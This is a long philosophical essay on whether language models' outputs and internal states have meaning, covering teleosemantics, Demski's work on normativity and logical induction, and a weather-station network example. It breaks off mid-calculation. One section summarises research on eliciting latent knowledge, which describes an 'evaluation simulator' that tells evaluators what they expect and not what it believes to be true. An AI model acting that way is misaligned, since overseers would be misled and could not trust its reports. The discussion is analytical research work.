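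They argue that model outputs *seem* meaningful because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote them, as they might with a sentence an ant accidentally traced in sand. Readers choose the interpretation from which they can expect to learn most. This explains how we read the text, but not why reading it as ordinary English gives correct answers to so many different questions. The text's origin in human writing helps explain that. So most model output probably does have meaning, at least meaning inherited from that writing.

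### Meaningful outputs and beliefs

A printed timetable can contain the meaningful and true sentence "the train leaves at three", but the timetable doesn't believe anything. A dog can believe that it is about to get dinner without being able to produce a sentence. The arguments about model outputs therefore don't settle whether models have beliefs:

| | Are the outputs meaningful? | What the meaning depends on | Must the model have beliefs or intentions? |
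|---|---|---|---|
| Leighton | Yes | People's use and correction of the outputs | No |
| Grindrod | Yes | An existing language and its naming practices | No |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Mostly; new names are a problem | Human writing in the training data | Perhaps, for new names |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Yes | The developers' intentions | No |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | The speaker's own intentions | Yes |

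Grindrod doubts that a model trained only to predict text has mental states with content, but he still holds that it uses words meaningfully.

Brandom takes beliefs to be the commitments people express when they make sincere claims. Whether a model has beliefs then depends on whether the commitments its outputs express are its own. People now usually assign those commitments to someone else. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Leighton likewise assigns responsibility to developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. But a ruling on who must pay doesn't determine who believes what, since an employer may have to pay for a false statement that an employee believed.

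At the weather station, the practice of giving reasons settles the meaning of the umbrella warnings fairly well. People complain when they carry an umbrella all day and it doesn't rain, and the station can't defend itself by pointing out that the pressure fell or that the record-keeper wrote "rain". So the warnings mean that it will rain. It doesn't follow that R means this too, since nobody asks R for reasons and R can't withdraw anything. If correction gives R content, it must be the correction in training, when the network's weights change because its output didn't match the log.

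## Content fixed by what training selected for

R is what remains after ten years of correction against the log. Evolution similarly shapes an animal's senses by preserving whatever helped its ancestors survive. According to teleosemantics, such a history gives a state its content. The state means whatever selection shaped it to track, and it is mistaken when it fails to track that. On this view, R could be mistaken even though it takes part in hardly any inferences and nobody asks for reasons.

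### Functions and failures

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, while the noise made no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most defenders of teleosemantics use this kind of history to define a thing's function as whatever led selection to favour things of its type. So a thing can have a function it cannot perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. A function can also be lost over time, as with penguins' flippers, which descend from limbs that evolved for flight.

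History therefore provides a standard of correctness that dispositions alone could not. If someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, nothing in that disposition makes the answer an error. But if the disposition comes from a habit that the person kept because it usually gave correct sums, the habit has a function and fails to perform it here. However, defenders accept that claims about functions don't imply anything about what anyone *ought* to do, so the theory won't satisfy someone who thinks, like Brandom, that content depends on real commitments.

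Ruth Millikan developed one of the first theories of this kind in 1984. She treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, which can be two animals or two parts of the same animal. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. For Millikan, the slap means danger at that place and time, because that is what slaps had to correspond to when diving helped beavers survive in the past. Slaps can mean danger even if most are false alarms, as long as enough of them were right for the habit of diving to help beavers survive. Correlation therefore matters much less than in a simple causal theory.

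In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run up trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive.

A new signal can also have a truth condition. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the direction and length of the run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and this rule applies even to a dance no bee has performed before. Kripke's sceptic could point out that all past dances also fit a deviant rule, on which any new direction stands for its opposite. A defender of the view that selection fixes content can reply that the deviant rule fits the bees' past successes but does not explain them. This reply seems right, though it assumes that some properties are better suited to explanation than others, as Lewis did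 in appealing to naturalness.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. Usually this is an insect, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls by. In both cases, a signal from the frog's visual system triggers the tongue. Millikan thinks the signal means that there is frog food there. The tongue's function was to feed the frog's ancestors, and it did so only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

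Karen Neander disagreed, holding that the content of such a signal depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to. Frogs' eyes evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so when a frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes are working properly. On her view the signal is true, and the frog is unlucky that this small dark thing isn't edible.

Neander also objected that Millikan's method makes contents too specific. An infected fly would have done the frog's ancestors no good, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it, so the frog's signal should apparently mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of signalling this only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, which it isn't. This reply avoids the overly specific content, but it makes content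 depend partly on what the visual system can detect, which brings Millikan's view somewhat closer to Neander's.

The two approaches disagree even more about a story by Paul Pietroski. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state caused by red things. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski finds this absurd and thinks the state means that something is red. The same problem could arise with trained networks, because whatever made a state useful in training may be something the network can't detect.

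Nicholas Shea, in a more recent account, starts with the outcomes that evolution or learning has led a system to produce reliably. The relations between its inner states and the world that explain how it produces those outcomes fix what the states represent, provided the system makes use of those relations. For instance, a rat's brain contains cells that fire when the rat is in particular places, and the connections between these cells match the layout of its surroundings. If the rat uses this match to plan shortcuts to food, the cells represent places. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, so his account extends naturally to trained networks.

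None of this fully settles whether a content concerns a distant condition or the nearby signal of it. Fred Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it down towards mud that contains little oxygen, where it can live. A bar magnet can pull it upwards to its death. When that happens, the magnets may have wrongly indicated safe mud or correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Because the bacterium has only one way of finding the mud, selection for finding mud was also selection for following the field. R raises the same problem because the network detects coming rain mainly through the barometer.

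Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. The station could add a camera that photographs clouds and then retrain the network. If R then also rose before rain in response to the photographs, "the pressure is falling" would be a less plausible reading of R. But this wouldn't rule out "the record-keeper will write 'rain'", because the retraining would use the same log.

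### Swampman and the lucky network

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a perfect copy of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing his articles. But no process of selection shaped its brain, so on a teleosemantic theory its states have no content, at least at first. Many philosophers consider this a strong objection to the theory, although Davidson believed that Swampman would have no thoughts.

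In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two language models with identical weights. One was trained in the usual way, while the other started with random weights that happened to match the trained model's exactly. They argue that only the trained model has states that are about anything, even though both would give the same answers to every question. Without a history, nothing makes some of the second model's answers successes and others failures, they argue. They add that even a short period of further training would begin to give the second model's states functions.

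This is less strange than it sounds, because if people tried out the lucky model and kept it for its accurate answers, that choice would itself be a kind of selection. Ordinary copies of a model aren't Swampmen either, since a company copies weights because of what training did to them, much as a chick inherits genes with a history. But if content depends on history, nobody could determine what a model believes just by examining it, even with a complete description of its weights and activity.

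### Why a map is about its territory

In *Normativity*, Demski looks for a theory of reasoning without fixed rules. He has also adopted a form of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately.

This explains an asymmetry that correlation cannot. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the record-keeper's log is right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry ones. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information,

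I(X; Y) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ],

which comes to about 0.53 bits here. Swapping X and Y leaves the formula unchanged, so the rain carries exactly as much information about the log as the log does about the rain. Yet the log is about the rain, and the rain isn't about the log. Demski's explanation is that the record-keeper changes the log to fit the weather and doesn't change the weather to fit the log. A cartographer likewise redraws a map when a street moves. With an architect's plan it is the other way round, because builders change the house to fit the plan, and plans accordingly resemble desires more than beliefs.

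Demski also thinks this account handles wholesale error better than theories on which a set of beliefs means whatever it fits best. Suppose a blindfolded woman thinks she is in London when she is in Paris. Her detailed picture of the streets around her could be wrong in every respect, and some other city might fit it better. Her beliefs are still about her surroundings, because her mind formed each of them to get those surroundings right. A charitable interpreter can reach the same answer by considering the rest of her beliefs, but Demski's account doesn't require those to be mostly true.

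### Alice, Bob and the coin

To make this precise, Demski needs a way to tell when something has been optimizing for accuracy. He proposes that one agent can recognize it in another by being willing to take over its conclusions. Alice *endorses* Bob's credence in a claim *x* if

P_Alice(*x* | "Bob's credence in *x* is *p*") = *p*.

In words, on learning that Bob's credence is *p*, she would adopt *p* as her own.

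In Demski's example, Alice and Bob both give a tossed coin a 50% chance of having landed heads. Bob then looks at it. To add some numbers, suppose that the light is poor and Alice knows that Bob reads a coin correctly 99% of the time, whichever side is up. If he sees what looks like heads, his credence in heads becomes 0.99. On learning this, Alice calculates

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99,

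so she endorses his credence. She doesn't have to think him infallible, only better informed than she is.

The quotation marks in the condition stand for a translation. Before it is translated, Bob's state is just a fact about his head that varies with the coin. If Alice translates it as a credence in *tails*, then after learning that he has 0.99 credence in "tails", she would have only 0.01 credence in tails, and the condition would fail. So she can find out what his state means by looking for the translation on which she would adopt his credence as her own.

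The condition is too strict. If Bob reads coins correctly only 80% of the time but becomes 99% confident that a coin landed heads, Alice will adopt 80% confidence instead of 99%. Bob is overconfident, but he surely still believes it landed heads. In Demski's more general version, which covers choices, Alice endorses Bob's choice as serving a certain goal if, on learning what he chose, she would choose the same thing in pursuit of that goal. If both want to guess the coin correctly, she will copy Bob's guess despite his overconfidence, so under this version it counts as a guess about the coin.

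But now the condition seems too generous. Someone who wants to know a tree's age and learns that its stump has 80 rings will guess 80 years. If we treat the rings as a choice of a number, they pass the test, although nothing optimized them to record the tree's age. The lucky network also passes once Alice has checked enough of its answers. So endorsement captures how something looks to a well-informed observer and leaves out the history that Millikan considers essential. It can show how one believer recognizes another, but it doesn't yet explain how anything comes to have beliefs. Demski admits that the account borrows its notion of belief from other theories, since Alice must already have credences of her own, and he hopes that a fuller version will derive them.

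Meaning also becomes relative to an observer or to a process of optimization. Scientists and the general public enforce different uses of the word "theory", so it has one meaning relative to scientists and another relative to everyone else. Demski accepts this relativity and applies it to lying. If a poor man says "I am very wealthy" to impress someone, he has chosen his words for their effect rather than their accuracy, so in Demski's technical sense his own use gives them no meaning. They still have a meaning in English, because other speakers correct misuses, write dictionaries and discourage lies, and relative to that wider process what he said is false. Demski grants that in the ordinary sense the man means that he is wealthy. That sense seems worth keeping because it explains why he picked those words, which would not have impressed anyone if they had meant something else.

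### Whether language models learned about the world or about us

A language model trained only to please its readers would be much like this liar. Its sentences would have their usual English meanings, but its training would not have selected for their truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think actual training does better at fixing content. They ask how the vectors in a model that has only ever processed text could be about dogs, uranium or rainstorms, regardless of how readers interpret them. They answer that the vectors must carry information about those things, and that some process must have selected them for carrying it. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them. The second condition is harder to meet, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think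 training satisfies it, as do Goldstein and Levinstein.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the training that follows text prediction. Suppose raters prefer "1989" to "1991" as the answer to when the Berlin Wall fell, because it is accurate. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If an internal state helped to produce "1989" by carrying information about when the wall fell, the state persists for that reason. Its success depends on when the wall actually fell, not just on which words tend to follow which. A model that is often wrong can still have such states, because a state can fail at its function. Grindrod objected that such a marginal stage of training can't make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that meaning and ability are separate, since simple animals have states with content and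 an impressive system might have none.

More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone can be enough in some domains. People can describe a situation in a huge number of ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. Their clearest case is Othello-GPT, which learned to track a board from lists of moves. However, the list of moves determines the position on an Othello board, so the network's states could equally well be summaries of the text. Descriptions of the weather don't determine the weather in this way, because they can be wrong.

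Coelho Mollo and Millière think that merely connecting a model to a camera or a robot doesn't help determine what its states are about. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, but it isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so the body adds nothing to the content of the model's states. This reasoning doesn't apply to newer systems that learn from the results of their own movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that models have contents that match no human concept, because models' training history is so unlike ours.

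*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that text prediction produces states that represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper also denies that understanding requires states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models understand nothing.

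The two sides would agree about the Berlin Wall if raters were always right. To separate them, we have to ask what training would have reinforced if the raters had been wrong. Suppose most raters think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and mark down an answer that denies it. Training then makes the true answer less likely. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly stays hungry no matter what anyone thinks, but a model that gives a false answer is rewarded as long as the rater approves. The rater's verdict plays the role in training that food plays for the frog, which favours the view that models track what people believe.

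Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar argument in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolved to feed and flee. Cojocariu argues that it explains little about systems selected for producing adequate language, because their training gets its connection to the world from human raters. But this indirect connection can't be the whole problem, since a sniffer dog can learn to detect explosives even though its handler decides when it gets a treat. The test is whether the dog would follow the smell or the handler's cues if the two conflicted.

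Developers also rewrite the instructions for raters, check answers against reliable sources, and retrain models that users catch in falsehoods. This selection is slower than selection by ratings, and it favors truth, though imperfectly. So raters' opinions may have shaped a state in the short run while the facts shaped it in the long run, and Demski's relativity allows both descriptions. The practical question is what the model will do on a topic where those opinions and the facts conflict.

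### A weather reporter that predicts its examiners

An AI system may know things that its developers can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge asks how to train such a system to report its beliefs about those things honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on the system's answers can't guarantee that it will.

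The main example is a weather reporter. It receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question to answer. During training, it scores 1 for a correct answer about a measurement and 0 otherwise. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but nobody measured that, so they can't base the score on it directly. Sunshine affects the measurements, though, so the reporter may be able to infer it.

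Friedl and colleagues represent the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which also includes the reporter's decision and its score. They distinguish the true model of the environment from the reporter's own model, which represents its beliefs. An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the reporter considers most likely. More exactly, the answer *y* to a question about a variable Y is honest if

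P_reporter(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_reporter(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′,

where *o* is everything the reporter observes. If its credences are 0.6 in sunshine, 0.2 in rain and 0.2 in fog, the honest answer is "sunshine", even if it was foggy. A football referee who trusts a generally reliable linesman and makes a wrong call is honest in the same way.

Friedl and colleagues show that an agent with enough information and ability will be honest exactly when it is truthful. They rely on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that very capable agents must learn an accurate causal model. Rewarding true answers may still not produce honesty, because an evaluator has to decide which answers are true, and an agent could learn to give the answer that the evaluator would judge correct. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

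Suppose the evaluators infer sunshine from the temperature, and are right every time during training. Later, someone puts a heater next to the thermometer. The reporter learns of this but the evaluators don't:

| Situation | Actual weather | Evaluators' verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, warm day | sunny | sunny | "sunny" | "sunny" |
| Training, cool day | cloudy | cloudy | "cloudy" | "cloudy" |
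| Later, heater by the thermometer | cloudy | sunny | "cloudy" | "sunny" |

The theorem covers any training strategy that bases feedback only on what the agent does and does not favor one agent over another when both perform perfectly in training. If the evaluators never make a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation, such a strategy may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

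The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluators will give. As long as the evaluators are right, the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation gets full marks in training, so a strategy that treats all agents with full marks equally may produce it. When the evaluators are wrong, this agent gives their answer even though it knows from its accurate model that the answer is wrong, so it is being dishonest.

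A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth, then *every* agent that performs perfectly is a simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect if they leave the two best guesses the same.

### What the theorem assumes

The first theorem shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but it doesn't show that an honest agent is unlikely. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference, which means that for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Real training isn't neutral between all the functions that fit its data. It may favour honest reporting, because predicting evaluators takes extra machinery, or it may favour the simulator, if evaluators' opinions are easier to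 predict than the facts. The theorem doesn't establish which agent training favours, but it does show that perfect marks can't determine which one it has produced. It also leaves open whether feedback based on a model's internal states could help.

The argument resembles Kripke's in structure. "Plus" and "quus" give the same answer to every sum the woman has done, just as the two goals lead to the same answer to every training question. But Kripke's sceptic asks what she means, whereas Friedl and colleagues take the meanings for granted. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They also give the agent a subjective model from the start. They describe this as using "belief" in a common-sense way, without taking a stand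 on whether AI systems have minds. They acknowledge that it is unclear what honesty would mean if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

So the honest reporter and the simulator in the table have the *same* belief, that it is cloudy, and differ only in what they say. The theorem therefore can't show that either has a state that means "cloudy" rather than "the evaluators will say 'cloudy'". Friedl and colleagues chose between these meanings when they labelled the variables.

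The theorem still bears on teleosemantics, because if the evaluators were right throughout training, the scores are the same whether training selected for true answers or for answers that match the evaluators' verdict. The scores therefore can't be used to decide between Coelho Mollo and Millière and their critics. The companion theorem seems to favor the critics, since real raters make predictable mistakes, but it only shows that capable models will output what raters believe. The simulator in the proof also has an accurate model of the weather, and without it would find the evaluators' mistakes hard to predict. It doesn't follow that training replaces beliefs about the world with beliefs about people.

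### Rain or the log

R raises the same question in miniature, and here the loss function allows a calculation. Suppose that on mornings with certain readings it goes on to rain 80% of the time, and that the record-keeper sleeps through one rainfall in ten but never writes "rain" on a dry day. The log then has "rain" on 72% of those days. If *c* is the chance of a "rain" entry, the expected loss is

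−*c* log *p* − (1 − *c*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *c*. So training pushes *p* towards 0.72, not 0.8, and *p* at least seems to track the log.

It doesn't follow that R does. R might stand for an 80% chance of rain, and the weights between R and *p* might then lower that figure to allow for the record-keeper's naps, much as the simulator believes one thing and says another. Or R might already include the allowance. R has no scale of its own, so the same weights fit both descriptions.

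If only the weight adjustments count as selection, R's content is most plausibly "the record-keeper will write 'rain'", because nothing else about the day ever affected the loss. But the station also selected the whole network, because its warnings kept people dry. It would have replaced a network that matched the log perfectly but let people get wet. Relative to the station's choice, R means that it will rain, and the needless warning on a dry morning comes from a false state. That choice is more relevant to explaining why the station has the network and what went wrong that morning. The history of weight adjustments is more useful for predicting how R will respond to new readings.

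The two histories become more alike if the station corrects its log before each round of training. When it finds a puddle on a day marked "dry", it can change the entry, so that training no longer penalizes the network for predicting rain that day. The loss then depends on a log that people keep revising to fit the weather. But the station can only correct the mistakes it notices, and its methods for noticing them, such as trusting puddles over the record-keeper, may need correcting too.

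## A theory of reasoning in which no rule is held fixed

The station corrects its log by looking for puddles. After a burst pipe floods the yard, it may decide to trust puddles only when the road is wet too, and later it may want a better way of making such decisions. Demski argues in *Normativity* that such revision has no natural stopping point. What people should do depends on their goals and beliefs, and on how they ought to combine them. Whenever someone offers a complete list of what matters, others can reasonably doubt how to use it.

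Foundationalists about reasoning treat some set of rules as fixed. Demski's theory would be afoundational, meaning it would neither require a fixed foundation nor rule one out. He complains that philosophers who reject foundations tend to give up on theory. He wants a strong formal theory that makes weaker assumptions than usual, much as probability theory assumes less about the world than pure logic does.

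### Bayes' rule, the probability axioms and simplicity

Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction from the 1960s, combines the rules that people most often treat as basic. It uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. Before any evidence, a program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting credences are the method's prior. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted what happened.

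Demski objects to each part of this picture. He agrees that simplicity is an important guide, but he says we also want to judge hypotheses by other criteria, and he thinks a prior based only on length can favour harmful hypotheses. For example, some short programs might simulate intelligent beings who predict our observations accurately for years in order to mislead us later. The axioms of probability require certainty about every logical truth, but they don't help someone who hasn't yet worked out whether a statement is a logical truth. The number 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, so the axioms require credence 1 in this even from people who have never checked. Bayes' rule doesn't cover how their credence should change while they are checking, because they observe nothing new about the world.

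### Changing one's mind without certainty

Demski takes his alternative to Bayes' rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. His essay *Radical Probabilism* starts from the assumptions behind the rule. Suppose that someone who observes X becomes certain of X, and that the observation doesn't change how likely they think anything else is *given* X. If P stands for their old credences and P′ for the new ones, then for any claim A,

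P′(A) = P′(A | X) = P(A | X),

which is Bayes' rule. A further assumption, empiricism, is that credences change only in this way. Radical probabilists keep the laws of probability but give up these other assumptions.

Jeffrey was uncomfortable with the idea that observation makes anyone certain of anything. Suppose a woman looks out at dusk, and her credence that the street is wet rises from 0.3 to 0.8. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 if the street is wet and 0.05 if it is dry. Her credence in rain then rises from 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.305 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.73, although she is not certain the street is wet. Radical probabilists also allow her to lower the 0.9 without any new observation, for example if she remembers that a cleaning truck hoses down the street on Tuesdays.

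A defender of Bayes' rule can answer that she was at least certain that the street *looked* wet, or that a machine would be certain that its camera sent a particular signal. Demski replies that the machine would then need a model of everything that can go wrong between the street and the signal. This objection is practical and doesn't show that the defender is wrong in principle.

Radical probabilists allow credences to change without an observation, but Demski says they trust only the results of what he calls a virtuous epistemic process. Someone may expect an evening's careful thought to improve their opinions, and so accept in advance whatever credence it leads to, but they wouldn't accept one that came from a blow to the head. Alice's endorsement of Bob's credence works in the same way, except that in this case the better-informed person is one's own future self. Demski acknowledges that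 the axioms don't imply any of this, and that he only considers it a sensible interpretation of them.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a precise theory of how credences can improve through thinking alone. It treats the credence in a mathematical sentence as the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs that run in a reasonable time, and the market has to set its prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose tickets of the form "this digit of π is 7" sell for 30 cents when nobody has calculated the digit yet. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a program that keeps selling these tickets makes about 20 cents on each, on average. The market can stop these profits only by lowering the price to about 10 cents.

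This loosens all three rules that Demski criticized. *Radical Probabilism* notes that the credences at any moment obey the laws of probability only approximately. They needn't follow Bayes' rule either, and a program that finds a better guide than simplicity can profit from it and so move the prices.

Demski asks whether we need to find a right foundational level at all. Logical induction might be that level, with the older rules one level too low, but the next level up might then turn out to be the right one. Logical induction also leaves some disagreements open. According to Demski, two logical inductors eventually have reason to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback. On sentences that nobody can prove or refute, neither has to trust the other, even if the other has been running for much longer.

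### Uncertainty at every level

Demski wants a single framework in which a system can be uncertain at every level, including about how to handle uncertainty. He wants it to include a level that oversees itself, so that adding another above it gains nothing. This is his response to the worry that the framework would only be one more level, with doubts of its own. He compares it to the size of an endless collection, which doesn't grow when one item is added (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀), whereas putting one more item after an endless list produces a longer ordering (ω + 1 > ω).

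People's beliefs and values depend on a finite number of neurons, so an explanation of how they *do* reason must end at some point. Demski thinks the question of how they *should* reason needn't end there. People can notice a habit that evolution gave them and ask whether it makes sense by their current standards. He holds that in this normative sense there is no ground truth about human values, only a process of revision. Through that process, people can change their minds about any particular thing, including what makes a process of revision legitimate.

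This sounds like coherentism. In the comments on *Normativity*, one reader compared the mind to Otto Neurath's ship, whose sailors have to rebuild it at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Demski accepts the comparison, but he objects that coherentists usually define coherence, for instance as obedience to the laws of probability, and then hold that definition fixed. This is a fair criticism of theories that reduce coherence to a formula, but it doesn't apply to Sellars, who offered none.

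### Learning how to learn

*Learning Normativity*, a companion essay, turns these ideas into a plan for machine learning. Its main example is language. Children learn correct usage despite hearing plenty of mistakes, although nobody can state all the rules. Even fluent speakers sometimes take back what they have just said. Jérémy, who reviewed the essay with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct usage to learn. Journalists and novelists have different standards for handling facts, and compelling writing isn't just more grammatical writing. A system could still learn several sets of norms and when each applies, but the objection makes it less clear what it would mean for the system to surpass its teachers.

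People can correct a system's answers, the way it reached them, and the way it learns from corrections, but they can only continue this for a few levels. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that lessons from one level must therefore carry over to the others. Otherwise the system would remain very unsure how to learn, and so could hardly learn anything.

Demski's own first attempt at such a system used quantilizers. A quantilizer takes the options that some fairly safe source would produce and chooses at random from the top few per cent, rather than picking the best option it can find. If the source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a disastrous option, choosing from its top 10% raises the chance to at most 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer needs a way to rank options, a safe source and a percentage. Demski lets other quantilizers choose these three settings, and still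 others choose the settings of those quantilizers, until a further round makes no difference to the range of likely results.

He found two faults in this design. A harmful program at the start could introduce errors into its successors and then disappear, so later corrections would miss it. More importantly, the way people's feedback was translated into changes in the system was fixed, so the system could learn better values but couldn't use them to reinterpret what people had been telling it.

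### What revision might do to truth conditions

Another reader of *Normativity* objected that if a system can revise everything at once, its beliefs may have no truth conditions. On foundationalist accounts, a system's beliefs change but the correct way to use them doesn't, and this fixed use gives them their truth conditions. Revising one level at a time is harmless because processes outside that level still give its sentences a use, so the sentences in logical induction can be wrong and still mean something. Demski wants to settle what to believe and how to use beliefs at the same time, and the reader argued that this removes what gave beliefs their truth conditions.

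On the dry morning, R rose because the barometer fell. If a fixed rule requires R to rise on evidence of rain and set off umbrella warnings, then R was wrong, and training should make it rise less on such mornings. But if the network can also change the rule, it could leave R as it is and use it to track the pressure instead of to set off warnings. Either change removes the conflict. If the network changes R, we will say that R was false that morning, but if it changes the rule, we could just as well say that R was true and that the mistake was using it for warnings. A standard for choosing between these changes would help, but in Demski's framework the network can revise that standard too.

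The Topos Institute argues that nobody can settle what every word means and then look at the world to see which sentences are true, because the inferences a word supports depend on what else people believe. This point, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, suggests that people's use of language fixes the meanings of words and the truth of sentences together.

Two things can be fixed together without paradox, as when the equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 determine both *x* and *y*. But the equations have to stay the same while we solve them, and the objection is that a fully self-revising system can rewrite its equations. The best reply is that it can't rewrite everything that bears on the result. If the system decides that R is about pressure, people still get wet and still complain. A rule that is open to revision can also be in force today, so R can be false by today's rule whatever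 tomorrow's rule is. The objection therefore makes it doubtful that the system's own rules could supply truth conditions without outside help, but it doesn't show that a system with revisable rules has none.

### Whether "dog" is the real name of dogs

The reader also asked what Demski's theory implies about confused beliefs, and gave an example. Most children believe for a while that the words of their own language are the *real* words for things. Adults understand what such a child means, but they would struggle to explain "real" to an alien. A foundationalist can say that the child believed nothing, and only used a token that meant nothing because she wasn't following the rules. Someone who accepts a theory in which every rule can be revised can't dismiss the belief so easily.

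Demski replied that people establish the meaning of a confused concept through long deliberation about what it can be understood to mean, not by a rigid formula. In the meantime, a good deal is clear from how the child uses it. She thinks that a thing has a correct name, usually only one, and that she can learn it by asking her parents. She also thinks that other names are incorrect, so it makes sense to scold people who use them and teach them better ones. On this view, as on Brandom's, meaning has more to do with inferences than with correspondence to the world.

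The reader broadly agreed but thought this missed what was special about confusion. Unlike a belief that is merely wrong, a confused belief has no coherent use. Someone can start from one situation, adjust their reaction in ways that seem appropriate at each step, and arrive back at the start with a different reaction. Suppose a girl says "dog" is the real name of her pet. Her French grandmother calls it "chien", and the girl agrees that this isn't a mistake, because that is its name in French. She also agrees that French people are no worse at naming animals than anyone else. Asked again about her pet, she now says "dog" is just what her family calls it.

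An observer could describe her use exactly by adding that her answer depends on what she has just been thinking about. But a concept that openly depended on this would be a different, unconfused concept, because it is essential to hers that she thinks real names don't work that way. The observer could add this opinion to the description, then her opinions about that opinion, and so on. Eventually the description would also have to cover how she notices the confusion and gives the idea up, at which point she no longer has the confused belief.

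This makes it hard to assign her belief a single truth condition, but it doesn't follow that the belief is empty. The belief leads her to expect that her parents know what things are called and will correct her if she uses another word, and these expectations can be true or false. It also explains why she asks her parents. The judgments of Oza's person at the window seemed empty mainly because they explained nothing the person did.

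### An interpreter that learns what a speaker means

The same reader later proposed a model of learning in which even the meaning of feedback is open to revision. An interpreter starts with hypotheses about what a speaker's remarks mean. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the possible meanings of each remark, including the possibility that it means nothing. The model's guiding principle is that speakers have authority over what they mean, so the interpreter favours hypotheses under which speakers' apparent statements about their own remarks are true.

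In the worked example there are two remarks and two hypotheses, and the interpreter gives each hypothesis a credence of 50%.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Remark 1 | 90% "It's cold"; 10% nothing | 90% "It's raining"; 10% nothing |
| Remark 2 | 80% "What I say about local conditions is always true"; 20% nothing | 80% "What I say about local conditions is true 60% of the time"; 20% nothing |

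The interpreter's own credence is 0.1 that it is cold and 0.3 that it is raining. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives remark 1 a 45% chance of meaning "cold", 45% of meaning "raining" and 10% of meaning nothing. It gives remark 2 a 40% chance of meaning "always true", 40% of meaning "true 60% of the time" and 20% of meaning nothing.

To score hypothesis A on remark 1, the interpreter uses A's reading of that remark and the average reading of the other. If remark 1 means nothing, it can't conflict with anything. If it means "it's cold", the result depends on remark 2. There is no conflict if remark 2 means nothing. If it means "always true", the two fit only if it really is cold, which has probability 0.1. If it means "true 60% of the time", the fit is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. Altogether, A's score on remark 1 is

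0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.42) = 0.4672.

For remark 2 the interpreter uses A's reading of remark 2 and the average reading of remark 1:

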